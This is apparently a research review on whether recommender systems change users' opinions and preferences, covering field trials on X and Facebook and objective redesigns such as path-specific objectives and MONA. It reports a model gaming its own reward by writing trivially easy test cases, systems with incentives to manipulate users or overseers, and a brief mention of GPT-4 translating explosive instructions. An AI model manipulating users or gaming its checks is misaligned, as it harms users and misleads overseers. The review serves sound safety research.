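The extension showed what a different ranking could do, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X actually used. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the experiment. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on for these people and the effect of switching it off for everyone else.

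Switching it on moved people's views in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

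The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. Switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the asymmetry was probably due to changes in which accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists they did not follow, and some people then started following those activists. As a result, their chronological feeds came to contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off does not undo these follows, so users continue to see posts from many of the accounts it introduced them to.

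Switching the algorithm off had no effect, probably not because of too little data. That comparison included about three times as many people as the comparison for switching it on. Its estimate for all the policy and news questions combined was 0.02 standard deviations, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This interval excludes a full reversal of the 0.12 increase from switching the algorithm on.

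However, the two comparisons involved different people. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more frequent users of X. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such characteristics, but these people may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as wanting more control over what they saw. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

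### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, with 9,386 participants, from September 2024 to February 2025. Two raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of these also lowered toxic posts. The third added news from credible sources, the fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth replaced them with posts that contradicted party stereotypes.

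Taken together, the new rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. An index that combined these feelings with other survey questions fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The rankings had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news, their well-being, their empathy for the other side or their support for political violence. Participants still saw the normal rankings on their phones.

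The table compares the trials. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Trial | People and platform | What changed | Length | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 20,000 each on Facebook and Instagram | Chronological feed instead of algorithm | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
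| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 on an imitation of YouTube | More one-sided or more extreme videos | 23 minutes on average | Mostly none detected; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X | More hostile posts | 7 days | 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79) |
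| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 on X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 on X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | 0.03 SD less polarised (p < 0.05) |

### Why the results differ

The results of the experiment with hostile posts and the earlier study that Meta had approved can both be correct, although an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that they appear to contradict each other. The two experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and brings in others, whereas the extension selected posts specifically for their hostility. The experiments also took place on different platforms and during different elections.

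Some of the disagreement may also come from small effects and limited samples. A simple comparison needs about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial answers reduces the number needed, but experiments with around 23,000 people in total could still easily miss an effect of this size. A result of "none detected" is therefore compatible with the small effect that Stray and colleagues found.

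The trials are also short compared with the time people have spent on these platforms. By 2020, many Facebook users had been using an algorithmic feed for years, and had chosen friends and pages with its help. If the algorithm had already changed their opinions, three months without it might not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram. They cite some earlier evidence that people became less polarised when they stopped using Facebook altogether, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. The 2020 experiments could not test this explanation directly, because they had no group encountering the algorithm for the first time.

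Another limitation is that each trial changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. Suppose a platform's ranking rewards angry posts, and politicians become angrier in response. People in both the treatment and control groups will hear those politicians on television and hear about them from friends. Comparing the groups cannot detect an effect that they share. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because this would change the incentives of people who write posts, but they have not tested this.

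Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. A person may have supported the same party for decades but formed an opinion about a criminal investigation last month. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. But the content of the feed must also matter, because a week with more or fewer hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, while seven weeks on X's ordinary algorithm did not.

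### Opinions and preferences in the field

None of these field trials directly measured whether people's preferences changed, meaning what they want from a feed or value in their lives. A person can come to think the investigations into Trump are unacceptable and still want fewer posts about politics.

Following new accounts is the closest these trials come to evidence of a changed preference. It is an active choice, and it affects what people see after the algorithm is turned off. But someone might follow a conservative activist because the feed gave them a new interest in politics, or because they already liked such posts and merely found a new source of them. The experiment on X could not separate these explanations. The laboratory experiments with predicted ratings measured liking more directly, but mostly only minutes after people saw the prediction.

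### From an effect to an incentive

These trials show that feeds can change people's opinions, but not whether any system selected posts because they would have that effect. In three of the studies that found an effect, researchers designed the new ranking. The trial that switched on X's algorithm is more informative about an existing system, because the company's own ranking produced the effect.

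A ranking that predicts only immediate reactions could also have produced this effect. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had received about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. If posts by conservative activists attract many reactions, such a ranking will promote them, and some readers' opinions will change as a side effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, supports this general picture. The ranking showed more emotional posts hostile to other groups than a chronological feed did, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

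Another possible explanation is that a platform's owner wants to promote certain political views. The effects would then result from the owner's intentions, not from training a system to raise engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects they measured may depend on the owner's preferences. They also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

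An incentive to change opinions also depends on whether those opinions affect later engagement, and the field trials provide little evidence about this. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched to X's algorithm, but it could have risen because the posts were more appealing, even if nobody's opinions changed.

The evidence on hostility is also mixed. The Decoder reports that people in the re-ranking experiment spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes when they saw fewer hostile posts, whereas the earlier version of the paper found no significant effect on engagement. In the six-month trial, polarisation fell slightly overall. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These figures don't suggest that more polarised users are consistently more valuable to a platform, but they can't rule it out either, because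 the posts changed at the same time as the opinions.

### What a test of the incentive would need

One part of a test would measure whether changed users are worth more to the platform. Researchers could use the design from the end of the previous section, in which groups see different feeds and then a shared one, and also survey people's opinions. If the group whose opinions had changed reacted more to the shared feed, the platform would gain from having changed them. The researchers would also have to record changes in people's habits and the accounts they follow, because these could raise engagement without any change in opinion.

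A separate part would check whether training makes use of this gain. Researchers could train two copies of a recommender on the same immediate reactions. The first copy would also receive the true record of what each person did over the following weeks. The second would receive these later records shuffled among people with similar histories, so that the records no longer depended on which post a person had seen.

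In a made-up example, a sports post gets a reaction from 8% of viewers and has no later effect. A political post gets a reaction from 6%, but it makes people angrier, which leads to an average of 0.05 extra reactions per viewer over the next month. The first copy scores the political post at 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 and ranks it above the sports post, which scores 0.08. The second copy gives both posts the same average credit for later reactions, so it ranks the sports post higher. If the political post instead got an immediate reaction from 10% of viewers, both copies would rank it first, and comparing them would not show whether the first copy was acting on the incentive. The comparison is useful when the best post for immediate engagement differs from the best post for later engagement.

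A difference between the copies would show that the system responds to the delayed effects of its posts, but those effects might not involve opinions. The political post might earn later reactions because it introduces people to an account they enjoy. To find out, researchers could show random groups the posts that the two copies treat differently, then survey each group's opinions and what its members want from the feed. If the extra engagement disappeared when people's opinions stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the system chose those posts for their effect on opinions.

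The test would also have to include the company's A/B tests, since they can act as an outer loop. The company could compare its versions twice, once with people who keep the same version for months and once with daily samples like Google's. If a version won only in the long comparison, the reason would be something that had built up in its users. Surveys could then show whether this was a change in opinion, a habit or greater trust in the feed.

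Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they cannot retrain a platform's recommender or repeat its launch decisions. To do so, they would need access to its training data, its objective and its records of past tests. The dispute over the 2020 experiments suggests that they would also need a log of every ranking change the company made during the study. Comparing the two copies' choices would be relatively easy, because the researchers could run both on the stored histories of millions of users without showing anyone a post. Measuring opinions would be harder, since effects as small as those in the six-month trial may require tens of thousands of people to answer repeated surveys.

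## Can the objective be redesigned so that changing users no longer pays?

Carey and colleagues proposed removing the incentive to influence users' opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks a model predicts instead of the clicks users make.

### Clicks from the user as they were

The design needs a separate model of the user's opinions as they were before the system showed anything. A predictor uses this model to estimate how likely someone with those opinions is to click on each post, and the system's reward is the predicted number of clicks. Posts still influence the user's opinions, but no arrow runs from the influenced opinions to the objective. By the path test, the system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues point out that it still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to choose posts that suit the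 user.

In the earlier example of two ads for a game, this objective scores the plain ad at 0.20 and the teaser at 0.16, because it leaves out the curiosity that the teaser creates. The system therefore shows the plain ad, and its real total falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

The design works only if the predictor leaves out the effects of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

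### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs, illustrated the proposal with a system that plans five posts in a row. Each post appears as a link, and a user who does not click on it leaves the site. Users click on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on their first panda link with probability only 0.4, but reading one panda post makes them click on every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are

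cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

A system that maximises real clicks shows pandas. The redesigned system calculates as if the user's interest in pandas stayed at 0.4, which gives

pandas, by original opinions: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

It therefore shows cats, and the site gives up about half the clicks it could have had.

This result depends on cats being more attractive at the start. If users clicked on the first panda link with probability 0.6, the redesigned system would expect 1.38 clicks from pandas and would show them. It would turn 60% of its users into panda enthusiasts, with no reward for doing so and no reason to avoid it. A third objective, which subtracts one click for every user it converts, would show cats in both cases:

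| Objective | First panda link attracts 40% | First panda link attracts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | Pandas (2.0 against 0.97) | Pandas (3.0 against 0.97) |
| Clicks by original opinions | Cats (0.97 against 0.66) | Pandas (1.38 against 0.97) |
| Clicks by original opinions, minus 1 per converted user | Cats (0.97 against 0.26) | Cats (0.97 against 0.78) |

The second objective removes the system's incentive to change users, while the third tries to prevent the changes themselves. Carroll and colleagues' penalty for departing from safe shifts belongs with the third, since it counts a change against the system whether or not the system would have benefited from it. Designers who use such a penalty have to decide which changes are bad and how bad they are. The original-opinion objective avoids those judgements, but it does not protect a user whom the most clickable post would harm.

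Holtman made the same distinction. He noted that if every available post changes people's opinions, the system will cause some change no matter how it chooses among them.

He also doubted that a company could estimate users' original opinions well. It would have to infer them from past clicks, and in practice it would pool the clicks of many users and sort people into interest groups. That makes it hard to separate the opinions a person started with from those they picked up from the feed. Posts are not independent, so a predictor that assumes they are will make mistakes. Learning from one post per user would solve this problem but leave so little data that recommendations might become much worse for both users and the company.

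People also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If a television series makes a cat lover prefer pandas, a recommender that uses a frozen model of their opinions will keep recommending cats. The company can update the model, but the update will also include the changes that the feed caused.

### A second variable that moves with opinion

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that the redesigned system might still behave as if it were steering opinion. Their example is a mobile game in which a system picks each new player's first opponent and earns reward when the player buys weapons.

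In a game, a longsword and a flashier, more expensive weapon are equally good, and new players know this. But players who lose to a stronger opponent carrying the flashy weapon conclude that the weapon decided the fight, and buy it. To remove the system's incentive to mislead players, the designers reward it for the purchases it would predict if players still ranked the weapons as they did at first.

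This works if the flashy weapon is also a sword. Players learn how to use a sword from either opponent, so the choice of opponent affects only how they rank the weapons. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that they will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy weapon.

The argument fails if the flashy weapon is a mace, because a player who loses to a mace also learns how to use one. With invented prices, the system's data look like this:

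| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's ranking afterwards | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Equal | $2 |
| Mace | Maces | Mace is better | $10 |
| Mace | Maces | Equal | No data |

The new objective depends on the value in the last row, which has to be estimated because that case never occurs. In one model that fits the data, purchases depend on the ranking, and the estimate is $2. In another, they depend on what players have learned, and the estimate is $10. A system that uses the second model will keep choosing opponents with maces, as it did before the redesign.

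More data may not help much. A few players might learn to use a mace and still rank the weapons equally, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then plan for every player based on what the artist did.

Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that one variable can act as a proxy for another. Replying to Armstrong and Gorman, the team agreed that a system can influence a variable without having a control incentive on it, especially when that variable and the objective are statistically related. They said a control incentive exists when controlling the variable can be a means to the objective. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" in the 2021 paper to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because the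 system could learn to act as though it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The team accepted that there might be subtleties.

The new name makes the claim clearer but does not fill the missing row. An experiment might fill it by telling a random half of the players who faced a mace that the two weapons are equally strong, and then recording what they buy. It is harder to think of such an experiment for a news feed, where the same articles both teach people about a politician and make them like or dislike that politician.

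Holtman suggested also replacing the player's knowledge with its original value. The more variables designers replace this way, the less able the system is to earn money, and he remarked that at some point picking opponents at random would be simpler.

### A user model trained on changed users

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the diagram shows predicted clicks depending on a model of the user's original opinions, but doesn't show where the rule for predicting clicks came from. Companies commonly fit such rules to records of past users, including people whose opinions the feed had already changed.

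The panda example shows how this brings the influence back:

1. An earlier system offers 100 users the panda series. Of these, 40 click on the first link and then on the other four, so the log contains 260 offers and 200 clicks.
2. The company fits a predictor to the log, using each user's opinions at the start and the subject of the post. It learns that users with these opinions click on 77% of panda links (200 ÷ 260). In a similar log for cats, they click on 50%.
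3. The redesigned system maximises these predicted clicks and shows pandas to new users.

The system's choice still depends on how posts change people, even though the causal diagram has no arrow from any new user's changed opinions to the objective. If panda posts had changed nobody, the logged click rate would have been 40%, and the system would have shown cats.

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the diagram. Every variable gets a "mechanism", the rule that determines it from its direct causes. In this layer, a path runs from the rule for how opinions respond to posts, through the rule for predicting clicks, to the system's policy. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. By this standard, one can interpret the redesigned recommender as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

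Their standard, like Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering, is broad enough to cover a system that only follows tastes that have already changed. The panda system does more than follow tastes, because it shows pandas to newcomers who would rather see cats.

Kenton and colleagues think Everitt's team probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, but the published diagram fits either kind. They conclude that an analysis of the arrows is reliable only if no mechanism other than the system's policy depends on another mechanism.

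Training the predictor on only the first link offered to each user would fix it in this example. It would learn the correct 40%, but 160 of the 260 records would be discarded. The fix does not last if the same people return. Forty of the 100 users now always click on pandas and the other 60 click 40% of the time, so on the next visit users would click on 64% of the first panda links. A predictor that cannot tell the two groups apart would again rank pandas above cats.

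A company can also undo the redesign when it chooses what to launch. If it compares the cat and panda versions in an A/B test and counts real clicks, the panda version wins by 2.0 to 0.97. Choosing the winner then rewards the change in users' tastes that the training objective left out.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalised the original-opinion proposal. The designers first choose variables that the system should not use as a means to an end. The system then gets credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through those variables.

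Let Z be such a variable, for example the user's interest in a game, and let Z(a) be the value it would take after action a. Ordinary training chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a, Z(a))]

where U is the objective. A path-specific objective uses a default action a₀ to set Z, and chooses the a that maximises

E[U(a, Z(a₀))]

With the plain ad as the default, the teaser scores 0.16 and the plain ad 0.20. The path-specific effect of the teaser is the difference, −0.04. If there are later choices, the calculation assumes they follow the system's currently expected policy.

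Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a variable "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily cause harm. They list several ways for a variable to be subtle:

- There may be no ethical ranking of its values, as with political views.
- The designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking.
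- The system may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might if the variable were a market price.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

Designers also need to estimate Z(a₀), and the paper offers three ways to do so. A policy baseline simulates how the variable would develop under a policy the designers trust. A state baseline applies a rule for how the variable usually develops. A fixed state holds the variable at its present or initial value, as the original-opinion objective does. For a football fan at the end of the season, a fixed state would keep their interest at its peak, while a state baseline could let it decline over the summer. If the estimate depends on the action the system is evaluating, the incentive to change users returns.

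In the paper's simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person would stay where they are, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

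A recommender built on this principle would have no reason to create an interest in chess, but it could respond to a user who took up chess at school. It would respond the same way to an interest it had created by accident. When the researchers made their agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then used the open path.

### When indifference is not enough

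Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already think for themselves under pressure from many directions. But they add that stability could fail if the posts someone finds most interesting are also those that would radicalise them, because a system with no incentive to change the person's beliefs would still show those posts.

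They tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where showing people a topic always makes them more interested in it. They treated users' interests as delicate but considered it acceptable to build loyalty to the site. The recommenders still learned from clicks, but the outer loop scored them as if users' interests had followed one of the three baselines.

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. As the researchers intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before. Training took less than 15% longer. Rotating learners between copies of the site slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end, because the learners became more accurate.

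The drift continued under every version. Even random recommendations caused some, and an accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. So the redesign reduced the part of the drift that came from the incentive. The rest came from how the simulated users respond to good recommendations.

The objective is also difficult to calculate for real users, because experiments alone are not enough to determine it over several steps. For example, whether someone stays on a site affects their later clicks directly and also affects their beliefs, and the objective should count only the direct effect. Designers can separate the two effects in a simulation or by making further assumptions about cause and effect. They also have to observe beliefs at least partly, draw the right causal diagram and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this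 last step a complicated ethical decision.

### Shortening the horizon

A company could avoid most of these estimates by training a system only on the next click. In Holtman's example, this myopic system would compare 0.5 with 0.4 and show cats. Unlike a system with a frozen model of its users, it would also detect when someone had come to love pandas for other reasons.

A short horizon would miss any benefit that takes time to appear. In Google's search experiments, the long-term effect on users gave the company a reason to show fewer and better ads. A short horizon also fails to prevent harm that is rewarded immediately. The chat model that encouraged simulated drug users received approval within a single reply. A/B tests can also restore the longer horizon, as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did.

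*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover some of the lost foresight. Its method still maximises only the reward for the present step, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what actually happened. The paper uses the path test to prove that the system has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates one on all of them.

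Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the one-step method on language models and in a simple grid world, not on recommenders. In one test, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases and for code that passed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but very easy test cases, so it scored high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the one-step method, the model scored lower on its own tests, but its code did much better on the separate ones. The researchers ran each method ten times.

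This closely resembles changing users to make them easier to please, since the model used its first step to make its second step easier. The experiment shows that a shorter horizon can remove such behaviour even when the overseer can't detect it. It doesn't show how much worse a feed would perform with a shorter horizon, or whether anyone could judge the later value of millions of posts.

For a feed, the overseer might be an editor, or a model trained on editors' judgements. Suppose editors thought it worthwhile for people to learn about pandas and added 0.2 to the score of a panda post. The panda post would then outscore a cat post by 0.6 to 0.5, and the system would change users' interests because the editors had approved of the change. If the company instead trained the approval model on how much people clicked over the following month, the system would again be rewarded for changing users.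 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found the same problem in their own tests, where the model could again learn exploits that spanned several steps when approval depended on outcomes.

Their method leaves the system with an incentive to manipulate the overseer. It also can't correct the reward for a single response that scores higher than it should, such as one that flatters the user. And a system trained this way won't learn strategies that turn out well for reasons the overseer could not foresee. Because of this last limitation, and because present systems pose limited risks, the researchers do not recommend using the method to train them.

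### Asking users what they want

The objective could also use answers to questions such as "Was this post worth your time?" instead of clicks. It would then at least account for cases like those in Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, where the ranking promoted posts that users said made them feel worse.

Whether scoring the system on users' answers also removes the incentive to change users depends on when the company asks. If it asks after people have used the feed, the system's choice of posts can change their preferences, and through them the answers it is scored on. The 40 people who came to like pandas would presumably say that the panda posts were worth their time. Adomavicius and colleagues' experiments suggest that even displaying a rating can shift such answers.

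The system cannot influence answers collected before it shows the user anything. Like a fixed-state baseline, though, these answers go out of date. Most users will not answer many surveys, so the company has to predict the missing answers from behaviour. If it trains the predictor on people the feed has already changed, Kenton and colleagues' objection applies again.

Asking users about their preferences early does not guarantee that those preferences are uninfluenced either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of research in psychology and economics to argue that questions help form the preferences they are supposed to measure. People's answers depend on the order of the questions and on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear the share of patients who survive than when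 they hear the share who die, although the probabilities are identical. A company could prevent its recommender from exploiting this by fixing the wording and timing of every question in advance, but the chosen wording would still affect the answers.

Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limiting how far a system may move people's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them. Their paper is conceptual and does not test such a limit. Since the limit applies to the change itself, it would also restrict a system with no incentive to change anyone, such as one that shows pandas only because 60% of newcomers click on the first link.

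## By which preferences should a system that changes preferences be judged?

Rosa listens to folk music and dislikes opera. Her music service keeps recommending opera, and after a while she loves it. The service failed by the preferences she started with, because it played her music she disliked, but it succeeded by the preferences she has now. Rosa is glad about the change, but the service produced her gladness along with her new taste.

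A system that scores clicks by a user's original opinions evaluates recommendations by Rosa's initial dislike of opera, even after her tastes change, whereas reinforcement learning on real clicks uses the tastes she has when she is listening.

### A model with more than one self

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a framework for comparing such choices by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step.

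The extended model adds the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can also change. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the score that a person in state of mind θ would give to action a when it takes the world from state s to state s′. The reward is the person's own evaluation, which may differ from the clicks a company counts.

The variable θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues combine them because methods that infer what people want from their behaviour cannot reliably separate the three. They may treat a click on a misleading headline as a preference for misleading headlines. In Rosa's case, we assume that her taste itself changes.

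They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function that the system could bring about. Somebody then has to choose whose scores count. Over H steps, three simple choices are:

- initial preferences: Σ R_θ(0)(s, a, s′)
- current preferences: Σ R_θ(t)(s, a, s′)
- final preferences: Σ R_θ(H)(s, a, s′)

Suppose the service makes 20 recommendations, either all folk or all opera. At first, Rosa scores each folk song 5 and each opera −5. Three operas change her taste, and from then on she scores folk 1 and opera 10. If the service plays only folk, as it would by default, her taste stays the same. The table applies all eight of the paper's standards to these invented numbers:

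| Standard | Whose scores count | All folk | All opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Rosa at the time of each piece | 100 | 155 |
| Final preferences | Rosa at the end | 100 | 200 |
| Initial preferences | Rosa at the start | 100 | −100 |
| Natural preferences | Rosa as she would have been without the system | 100 | −100 |
| Current preferences, no influence allowed | Rosa at the time of each piece | 100 | Forbidden |
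| Myopic | Rosa now, for the next piece only | 5 | −5 |
| Privileged preferences | The Rosa that the designers choose | 100 or 20 | −100 or 200 |
| Agreement | Every Rosa the system could produce | Allowed | Forbidden |

Judged by current preferences, the three operas that Rosa dislikes score 30 points less in total than folk would, and each later opera scores 5 more. Opera therefore has the higher total from the tenth recommendation on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two states of mind where the change can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

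By final preferences, opera is ahead after only three pieces, because the new Rosa also rescores the operas that the old Rosa disliked.

The comparison by current preferences also assumes that a point means the same to both Rosas. If the new Rosa gives higher scores for the same enjoyment, and we halve her scores to correct for that, opera's total falls to 70 and folk wins. Scoring by initial preferences avoids this problem because it uses only one Rosa's scale. The agreement standard also avoids it, because it compares the policies separately by each Rosa's scores.

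### Standards that invite influence and standards that forbid it

Carroll and colleagues tested the standards on small invented cases. In one, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially scores each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. Seeing them would change his scores to −100 for each step without them and 100 for each step with them. Converting Bob is optimal by his current preferences if the system plans at least three steps ahead, and by his final preferences even if it plans only one step ahead.

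The paper argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly use the current-preference standard. This assumes that a click reflects the user's evaluation at that moment, and the experiments with toxic posts give some reason to doubt that assumption.

Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences protects the original Bob. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the company measures his preferences, then by the same standard the system should keep him that way, and even win him back if he changes his mind. The paper calls this lock-in. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because a person the system has locked in can sincerely report the same preference.

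Scoring a system by a user's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him even after he comes to hate the life. Scoring by natural preferences, the basis of the safe-shift baseline in the simulations, leads to the same result if he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

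These results use a broader meaning of incentive than the path test does. A standard creates an "incentive for reward influence" if every optimal policy makes the person's reward functions develop differently than they would without the system. This definition includes side effects, so even a myopic system can have such an incentive. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait pleases users immediately but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations.

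The two strictest standards avoid unwanted influence by letting the system do very little. Under one, the system must maximise current scores without changing how the person's reward functions develop. In most of the paper's examples, the system can meet this standard only by doing nothing.

The agreement standard, which the authors call ParetoUD, allows influence if every possible self accepts the result. For each θ that the system could bring about, the policy must satisfy

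E[Σ R_θ | policy] ≥ E[Σ R_θ | no action]

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one where switching to any other would make no self better off without making another self worse off.

In Rosa's case, each opera that replaces a folk song lowers the old Rosa's total by 10 points, so the standard forbids even one. Suppose the catalogue also has film songs, which the old Rosa scores 6 and the new Rosa 4. A programme of twenty pieces, with k operas and the rest film songs, is worth 120 − 11k to the old Rosa, and the standard requires at least 100. The service could therefore include one opera.

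The paper concludes that all eight standards either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Its cases are tiny, but one bad result is enough to show that a standard is not safe everywhere.

Another pair of examples suggests that a ninth formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. A digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges now, but she does once she has energy. The paper gives her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and some would want it to nudge Diana, but a formula based only on the numbers must give the same answer for both.

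Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the numbers leave out whatever makes a conspiracy theory worse than exercise, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information from users. On a platform with millions of items, designers would have to anticipate every case like Bob's or Diana's.

### When does influence become manipulation?

Instead of choosing between the two Rosas, one can ask whether the service influenced her in an acceptable way. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The teaser ad, which gives up some clicks now to make people curious and more likely to click later, shows how much these criteria differ.

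The system that shows the teaser has an incentive to make visitors curious, but it would have that incentive even if the teaser worked too poorly to be worth showing. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with random settings could happen to behave manipulatively, though this is unlikely, and that a language model could learn to manipulate by imitating human texts.

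A test of intent applies the criterion to the action the system actually chose. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome. By this test, as by the earlier ones, the system that shows the teaser intends to make visitors curious. It would not intend any annoyance that left their clicks unaffected.

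The full definition refines this rough version in two ways. An agent can intend several outcomes together when none would have been reason enough alone. It can also intend an outcome in only those circumstances where it believes its action makes a difference. In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender earns reward whenever a video plays to a user, who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender intends people to watch, but it does not intend the videos to play while they sleep, because it could not have affected that.

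In the same example, the user watches any video that is addictive or matches their taste for comedy or drama. The recommender earns the same reward for serving addictive videos as for matching the user's taste, and by this definition it intends the user to watch in both cases. We therefore cannot distinguish manipulation from good service by intent alone.

Ward and colleagues also propose testing for intent by fixing an outcome and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. For the teaser, researchers could recruit visitors who are already as curious as the teaser would make them and let the system adapt to them. If it switched to plain ads, that would suggest it had shown teasers to create curiosity. But the test works only if fixing the outcome changes nothing else. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to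 make it. The added sentence may simply have made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would take the refusal as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

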